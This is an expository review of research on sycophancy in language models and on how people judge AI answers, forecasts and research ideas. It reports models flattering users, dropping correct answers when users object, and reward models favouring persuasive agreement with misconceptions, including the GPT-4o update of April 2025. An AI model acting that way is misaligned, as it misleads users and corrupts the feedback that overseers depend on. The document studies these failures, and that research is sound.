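These models are long out of date, and newer ones vary widely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on questions they could reliably answer and measured how often a user's objections led them to abandon the answer. The paper reports that objections without any argument succeeded on 38.6% of these questions with Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% with Mistral-7B and 0.8% with Gemma-2-9B.

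### Persuasive answers to false beliefs

To find out whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sugar makes kids hyperactive. For each one they prepared a bare correction ("That seems wrong to me."), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They chose each persuasive answer by generating 4,096 versions and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

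The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred answers that agreed with a user's misconception over corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. This may be as much because the unexplained corrections were hardly helpful as because of sycophancy. The model usually preferred corrections with an explanation over agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

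Five crowd workers then judged each pair of an agreeing answer and an explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The paper charts their choices without stating percentages. The workers were told not to look anything up, so they could judge only by what they knew and how convincing each answer was. They weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than flattery.

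The researchers used a rough measure of difficulty, the probability that Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. This was below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions. The hardest group included some debatable claims, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true, so some of the choices counted as errors in this group may have been reasonable.

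Even so, the reward model was a poor guide on these questions. A model that was trying to deceive wrote 4,096 answers to each question, and the reward model chose one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A scorer that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced that to about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

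### Do raters prefer agreement in general?

These pairs were artificial. To study ordinary training data, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd workers' choices published by Anthropic, and tested which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favored truthful answers.

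Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, compared this collection with choices from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, which uses paid annotators in five countries and is meant to capture diverse values. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its grades matched the majority view of human graders about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

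| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three, both answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing is right. This weakens the simple theory that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it. But if most users in the data are right, a reward model could still learn from raters' sound choices to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

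The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims about morals or relationships stands out, and the site's users were judging replies to their own messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that feedback is more biased when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share any misconception in the question. The figure fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it, since the collections differ in many other ways and the gap for all claims was slightly larger among the crowd workers.

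### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training on such choices makes a model more sycophantic. Take a question that contains a false belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with it, $m_1$ the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, and $m_0$ the same average over the answers that correct the user. Here $r$ is again the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Ideal RLHF changes the probability of agreement by

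$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If $m_1$ is twice $m_0$, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing 33% of the time. One that starts at 1% ends at only about 2%. A model that firmly knows the answer therefore has little sycophancy to amplify, and the danger is greatest where it wavers.

When the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase. When it is weak, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

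To measure how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions that contained a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic, and picking from more answers increased the sycophancy further. On the other questions, the same procedure made the model more truthful. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of questions, but a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than it had been before RLHF.

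They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$. They did not test this remedy in training. It requires knowing which beliefs are false, and raters lack that information. It also requires a detector of agreement that the model can't evade with hints and selective framing.

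Replacing the human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose scoring rules emphasized values the researchers expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with rules that played the same values down.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

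The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved feedback from users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

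The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press these buttons are rating answers to their own messages, and nobody has trained them or asked them to check the facts. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The incident is evidence that users' reactions can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether paid raters' choices would have encouraged or limited it, because OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was based on.

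User feedback also misled the company when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

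### Personal advice

OpenAI also admitted that it had underestimated how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Even a careful rater has little to check such advice against, because the only description of the situation comes from the person asking. If someone describes a quarrel, for example, the rater doesn't have the other person's account.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how sycophantic advice affects people in a conflict. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to take steps to repair the relationship than those who talked to a more critical one. This may be partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. If these ratings were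 used as a reward in training, they would favor the advice that made people less willing to make up. Ratings collected after people had acted on the advice might be different.

Chatbots that know more about their users may make this worse. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when taken from a different person. A long analytical text on another subject lowered it slightly, so length alone wasn't the cause. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found increased sycophancy in most models tested, though GPT-5.1 became less sycophantic after simulated conversations.

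### Whether a source makes models less sycophantic

If sycophancy occurs because evidence is missing, it should decline when a document or image settles the question. Research on this is limited, and the results are mixed.

Having the source is not enough to stop models that work with images from accepting false claims about it. *PENDULUM* (2025) reviews earlier tests in which many of them went along with misleading text about a picture they had been given. In the medical tests of *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), the real scan stayed in the conversation while the user objected to the model's answer and presented a forged document. Models often explicitly rejected the forgery but still gave the user's wrong answer. Compared with an objection alone, the forgery made some models more likely to give in and others less likely.

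With text, the timing of a source may matter. The same paper describes work by Ping and colleagues (2026), who found that invented sources increased sycophancy when they came with the question but reduced it when they came after the model had answered. *SWAY* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model with and without evidence on debatable questions that no document could settle, such as whether the United States should continue fracking. When the model reasoned step by step, its sycophancy score was close to zero in both cases, so there was almost no room for a source to reduce it.

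A good test would also have to distinguish a model that yields to pressure from one that changes its answer for a good reason. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that factual sycophancy is a failure of the general ability to take in new information, in which the model gives a user's assertion too much weight. Training a model to resist users may therefore also make it resist a user who supplies a correct document. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern.

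Sharma and colleagues didn't include a second group of raters who could look things up, so their experiment can't show how much a source would have helped. Research on fact-checking provides some evidence on that.

### Giving raters the missing evidence

In early attempts to supply the missing source, the model found one itself. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and cited passages in its answers, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with exact quotations. A rater could then check whether the quotation supported the answer. But an answer can pass this check and still be false if the source is wrong. For example, a parenting website may well say that sugar makes kids hyperactive, and a model that quotes it accurately would pass the check while repeating a misconception.

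In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how best to help people check facts. They took 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers. Trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The participants were crowd workers who had no special training in fact-checking but could search the web.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, selected exact quotations from the results, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

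Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several workers 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI improved overall accuracy by

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6$$

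percentage points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. There were ten groups of about 72 people each. One group saw none of the AI's work, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table shows how often people in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

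| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but they did worse than chance when it was wrong, despite warnings on the page that it could be misleading. Showing them the AI's confidence as well didn't solve the problem. People who saw only the search results and quotations gained when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. A web page could still be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

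Across all 280 sentences, quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy. Since nine kinds of help were compared, one such result could be due to chance, and quotations' advantage over the version with reasoning and a verdict was not significant. There is much stronger evidence that verdicts mislead people when the AI is wrong.

Search results alone made no significant difference, so part of the benefit must have come from having the AI pick out the relevant passages. Debate, in which people saw one AI argument for each verdict, didn't help either (64.9%). The arguments were long, and the AI had no training in arguing both sides. The participants could also search the web themselves, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges could learn about the story only from the debaters.

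The researchers offered some participants a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but people still relied too much on the verdicts they saw and were misled by wrong ones. Checking was also slow, at about 14 sentences an hour across the ten groups, so one person would need over 40 minutes for a ten-sentence answer. Few developers would pay for that on every answer in a training set, which is a reason to send people only the doubtful sentences.

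In a follow-up, people who saw quotations decided the doubtful sentences by majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because this round was open to everyone who had taken part before. When the researchers later retested the same pool of workers, individuals working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to the workers' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made the workers less accurate.

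## Forecasts rated before the outcome is known

Crowd workers who saw the right quotations could correct factual claims because someone had already recorded the facts. A forecast includes such claims too, but its main claim is about something that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose a model gives a company a 70% chance of going bankrupt by the end of next year. A rater can look up the debts the model cites, check its arithmetic, and check the base rate, which is how often similar companies have gone bankrupt. If 60 of 200 companies with similar debts went bankrupt within a year, the base rate is 30%, and a forecast of 70% needs good reasons. If the model cites the loss of a major customer, a rater can confirm the loss but not that it justifies another 40 percentage points. Consistency between forecasts is easier to check. If the model elsewhere gives the company a 50% chance of avoiding bankruptcy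 over the same period, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

By the end of next year we will know whether the company went bankrupt, but not whether the chance was really 70%.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average over many questions of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

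If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the true chance of bankruptcy is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%.

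| Forecast | Score if bankrupt (70% of the time) | Score if not (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

On a single question, the worse forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time. The expected difference is only 0.04, and its standard deviation is about 0.18. For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, the number of independent questions $n$ must satisfy

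$$0.04 = 2 \times \frac{0.183}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which gives $n \approx 84$. Even with 84 questions, the observed difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in a large forecasting tournament, gives a similar figure from experience. It took about 100 questions, and nine months, to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

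Real forecasting questions are rarely independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions, asked in September 2024, about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain has a fair chance of beating everyone who gives honest probabilities, so the top performer in a large contest may just be overconfident and lucky.

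The Brier score also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. Suppose half of a test's questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. Predicting every rare event perfectly lowers the average score from about 0.15 to 0.125. Moderate skill on the 50% questions, enough to cut their score from 0.25 to 0.15, lowers the average to about 0.10.

### Whether people recognize good explanations

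A rater who can't wait for the outcome has to judge a forecast by its explanation. Direct tests of whether people can pick the more accurate of two forecasts this way are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Many forecasters wrote explanations of their forecasts, and the organizers collected ratings of the quality of some of them.

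In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these ratings with the outcomes. They also had a language model score each explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using base rates or oversimplifying, and combined the scores into one. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
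|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Combined pattern score | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Luck keeps any correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts low. In a related analysis, even a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season, a strong sign of skill, had a correlation of only 0.13 with single-forecast accuracy. But the pattern score's higher correlation shows that the explanations contained useful signs that the raters missed or ignored. The comparison somewhat favors the pattern score, because the researchers based its weights on which patterns went with accuracy in other forecasts.

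Length strongly influenced the raters. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated 0.62 with its average rating, but length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast. However, forecasters who wrote more did somewhat better over a season (a correlation of 0.30), presumably because careful people write more. Length would be useless for judging a language model's forecasting, since a model can write 500 words as easily as 50. Training on such ratings would reward long explanations, much as training on other kinds of approval can reward sycophancy.

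People judged explanations better in a second, more recent set of forecasts. Their ratings of how helpful an explanation was predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the pattern score did, though the ratings were still much weaker at identifying good forecasters. So people have some ability to judge explanations. The pattern score separated the worst third of explanations from the rest but hardly distinguished good ones from excellent ones. At best, reading explanations may let people screen out bad forecasts.

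### Checking forecasts against each other

Another approach ignores the explanation and asks the forecaster related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where nobody can tell whether an answer is correct. If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. For example, when they asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records in future years, it predicted records that got better and then worse again, which is impossible.

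*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures such errors by how much money someone could make from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and trades at those prices. Someone could sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other $1 if the Republicans win. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, for a guaranteed profit (called arbitrage) of at least 20 cents. The paper's measure uses a more elaborate market, in which an error counts for more when the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

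They tested eight language models, all now old, on ten kinds of check. The negation check requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%. The conditional check requires that

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$$

If a model gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 40% chance of surviving in court, it must give a 20% chance that both happen. The table shows how closely inconsistency on the arbitrage measure tracked the models' Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. For comparison, the last row does the same for errors on a general-knowledge exam.

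| Correlation with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did very well, but the combined score was only slightly better than the exam. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. With so few models and ten checks, the best check may also have done well by chance.

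A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong, because the rules only constrain how probabilities relate to each other. Giving one party 70% and the other 30% is as consistent as the reverse. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check without knowing anything, though it would fail the conditional check.

Consistency is therefore risky as a training target. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's forecasts to remove the arbitrage, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Consistency checks may be most useful for finding errors in forecasts that nobody can score yet. The researchers published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

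### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Some questions never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. They divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. The further a forecast $f$ is from the other team's median $m$, the smaller the prize, which falls in proportion to

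$$(f - m)^2$$

If I expect the other team to research the question carefully, my best guess about their answer is my best guess about the truth.

The method can fail if people expect little effort from each other. If forecasters were asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all answer zero without research and collect the full prize. Karger and colleagues argue that this becomes unlikely if forecasters know that at least one of the others will do the work. A forecaster may also ignore a valuable report that the other team probably hasn't seen, and friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance.

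In an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, rewarding people for matching a panel's forecasts worked nearly as well as rewarding accuracy. Participants forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. In a third group, a lottery decided who won. The median error was almost the same in the first two groups and clearly larger in the third. On a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave, the accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group.

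This experiment used questions with answers so that the researchers could check the results. They then tried the method on questions without answers. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths if no new policy were adopted, which could later be roughly compared with the actual numbers. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there had been nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring rewards a mistake that everyone shares, so a forecaster who had expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have earned less than one who repeated the common view.

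The forecasters' ranking of policies could still be right, since an error in the total may largely cancel out when comparing policies. Later research also found that banning large gatherings did little, but found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for long-range risks and for judging how insightful explanations are. Shared errors would be hardest to discover in these cases, and AI forecasters could make the problem worse because copies of one model would agree without doing any research.

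Even the best forecasters can be wrong together. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared error. Reciprocal scoring would have penalized anyone who said 50%, because that was far from the other forecasts.

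### Training on questions that have already resolved

Developers can score a model's forecasts without waiting if they ask about events that took place after its training data ends, because they already know the outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a fairly small model with the negative Brier score as the reward. This score is calculated from the actual outcome, so no rater or reward model has to decide which forecast sounds better. One version gave the worst possible reward, −1, to answers without a readable probability.

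A single outcome is still a noisy reward. A model can be right about a yes-or-no question half the time by chance, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Language models wrote about 52,000 of these questions from old news articles. A small model trained on them predicted events from May to August 2025 as well as much larger commercial models of the time. Training for accuracy also made its long-term predictions much more consistent, although forcing forecasts to be consistent had not reliably improved accuracy.

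Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained a model to search for evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates. On one test, training lowered its score from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are higher than ordinary Brier scores because many questions have more than two possible outcomes. Giving each outcome the same probability would score 0.771, so before training the model was only slightly better than someone with no information. On another test, training lowered its score from 0.612 to 0.528.

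A routine step in training can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. In a common method, the model answers each question several times, and the training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that with large groups, the division moves the forecast that training favors from the true probabilities $q_k$ to approximately

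$$\tilde{q}_k = \frac{q_k / \sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j / \sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is how much the rewards would vary within the group if outcome $k$ occurred. Take the company with a 70% chance of bankruptcy, and suppose the model's answers all lie close to 70%. Small differences between them change the reward by a factor of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ if the company fails and $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$ if it doesn't. The favored forecast becomes

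$$\frac{0.7/0.6}{0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4} \approx 84\%$$

As the model's answers rise toward 84%, the favored forecast rises further. This is one way a model can end up making forecasts close to 0% or 100%, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a risk of long training on outcomes. Ye and colleagues leave out the division. When they restored it, the model's probabilities got worse, although it picked the right outcome about as often.

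The outcome also doesn't show whether the explanation was sound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome. A model could therefore become more accurate while its explanations became less useful to a rater.

### Information from the future

Old questions are a fair test only if the model has no information from after the forecast date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model reading a central bank's statement from 2021. The model may have learned in training that inflation rose soon afterward, so it may not have to infer the rise from the statement.

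The choice of test questions can also reveal their answers. A 2025 paper by Paleka and colleagues gives the example of a question that could reasonably have been asked in 2021: whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a test in 2025 includes only questions with known answers, a forecaster who sees this one can infer that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Restricting a web search by date doesn't reliably keep out later information either. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the pandemic.

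Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected revealed the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on the uncorrected questions made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it learned to look for hints. They also took news only from fixed monthly archives and gave the forecasting model nothing published in the month before a question resolved.

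However careful the training, a model released in July 2025, like the one Ye and colleagues trained, can't practice on a five-year forecast with a known outcome until 2030, by which time it will be obsolete. The order of the questions also matters, because a model that learns who won an election before it forecasts the primaries already has part of the answer. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then always just learned about the preceding events, so it practices only short-term forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids old questions by training on live ones as they resolve. It reports better forecasts after eight consecutive days of training, but such a short cycle only works with questions that resolve quickly.

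### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. In Metaculus's latest comparison, in summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin, though people still took the top four individual places. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

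In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to adjust statistically because the humans and the AI systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also points out that an older model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly copied the prediction-market prices it was shown (a correlation of 0.994). Nobody has established how far the leading systems do the same.

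For ordinary raters, the comparison with the public matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that the best models were more accurate than the median forecast of the general public. An ordinary rater's feeling that a probability is too high is therefore a weak reason to mark it down. On short-term questions, a model's past scores are a better guide than anyone's impression of its latest explanation.

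Those scores may not carry over to conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. People need these forecasts to choose between plans. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying conditional forecasts using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

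## Research plans and advice rated before and after they are carried out

Research plans are harder to rate than forecasts because reviewers see results only for the plans that are carried out. A laboratory that has spent a year on one plan can't go back and try another, the way researchers can reload a game of Freeciv and try a different decision. When a company goes bankrupt, anyone can score every forecast made about it, including those nobody trusted. But suppose reviewers choose two research proposals out of ten. If one of the two fails, they learn that they overrated it, but they don't learn whether the best proposal was among the eight they turned down.

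A plan's result also depends on the people who carry it out. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and changes a researcher makes along the way can turn a poor idea into a successful one. Some harms appear only after the rating. For example, someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may regret it for years, even if they were happy with the decision for the first month.

### Ideas rated on paper

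For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts rate research proposals by people and by a language model. All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models, because one person can test such an idea in a few months without much computing power. The 49 human writers, mostly PhD students, each wrote one proposal for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five rated best. The AI proposals came from the now-obsolete Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, it generated 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. One of the researchers picked the ideas for another group of AI proposals.

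A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time. In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether each proposal came from a human or an AI.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas picked by Claude | AI ideas picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
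| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Both AI groups scored significantly higher than the human writers only on novelty. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since on average they ranked their proposals in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, and length has swayed raters of summaries and of forecasters' explanations.

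Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an impractical plan could still do well. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves put the same ideas near the top or the bottom. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, whose reviewers could see results.

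### The same ideas carried out

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Participants chose their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from a human or an AI. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

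| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterward. There is strong evidence that the AI ideas lost more points, since the difference in the drop was statistically significant on every measure. The evidence that they ended up worse is weak, because the final differences could be due to chance when each idea is counted once. Neither group did well, since even a 4 on the overall scale meant rejection by a major conference.

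Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper, "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterward, they could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Reviewers could have found some of the flaws earlier. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a reviewer could have discovered with a quick search.

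Another possible explanation is that people put less effort into carrying out the AI ideas. They worked fewer hours, 94 on average compared with 113 for the other group. But they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. They may also have worked fewer hours because of the ideas themselves, if a method that clearly fails leaves less to do. In six AI projects, participants used an automatic evaluation instead of a costly study with human judges, which weakened the results. Excluding those six projects didn't change the conclusion.

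Reviewer noise is a more serious concern. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while all the AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.53. The human ideas had scored 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. If these differences were luck, a second round of reviews would have moved both groups back toward their averages even if nobody had run an experiment. That could account for up to about

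$$(6.00 - 5.53) + (5.10 - 4.83) = 0.74$$

points of the 1.83-point difference between the two drops. So noise may explain as much as two fifths of the effect on this score, but probably not all of it.

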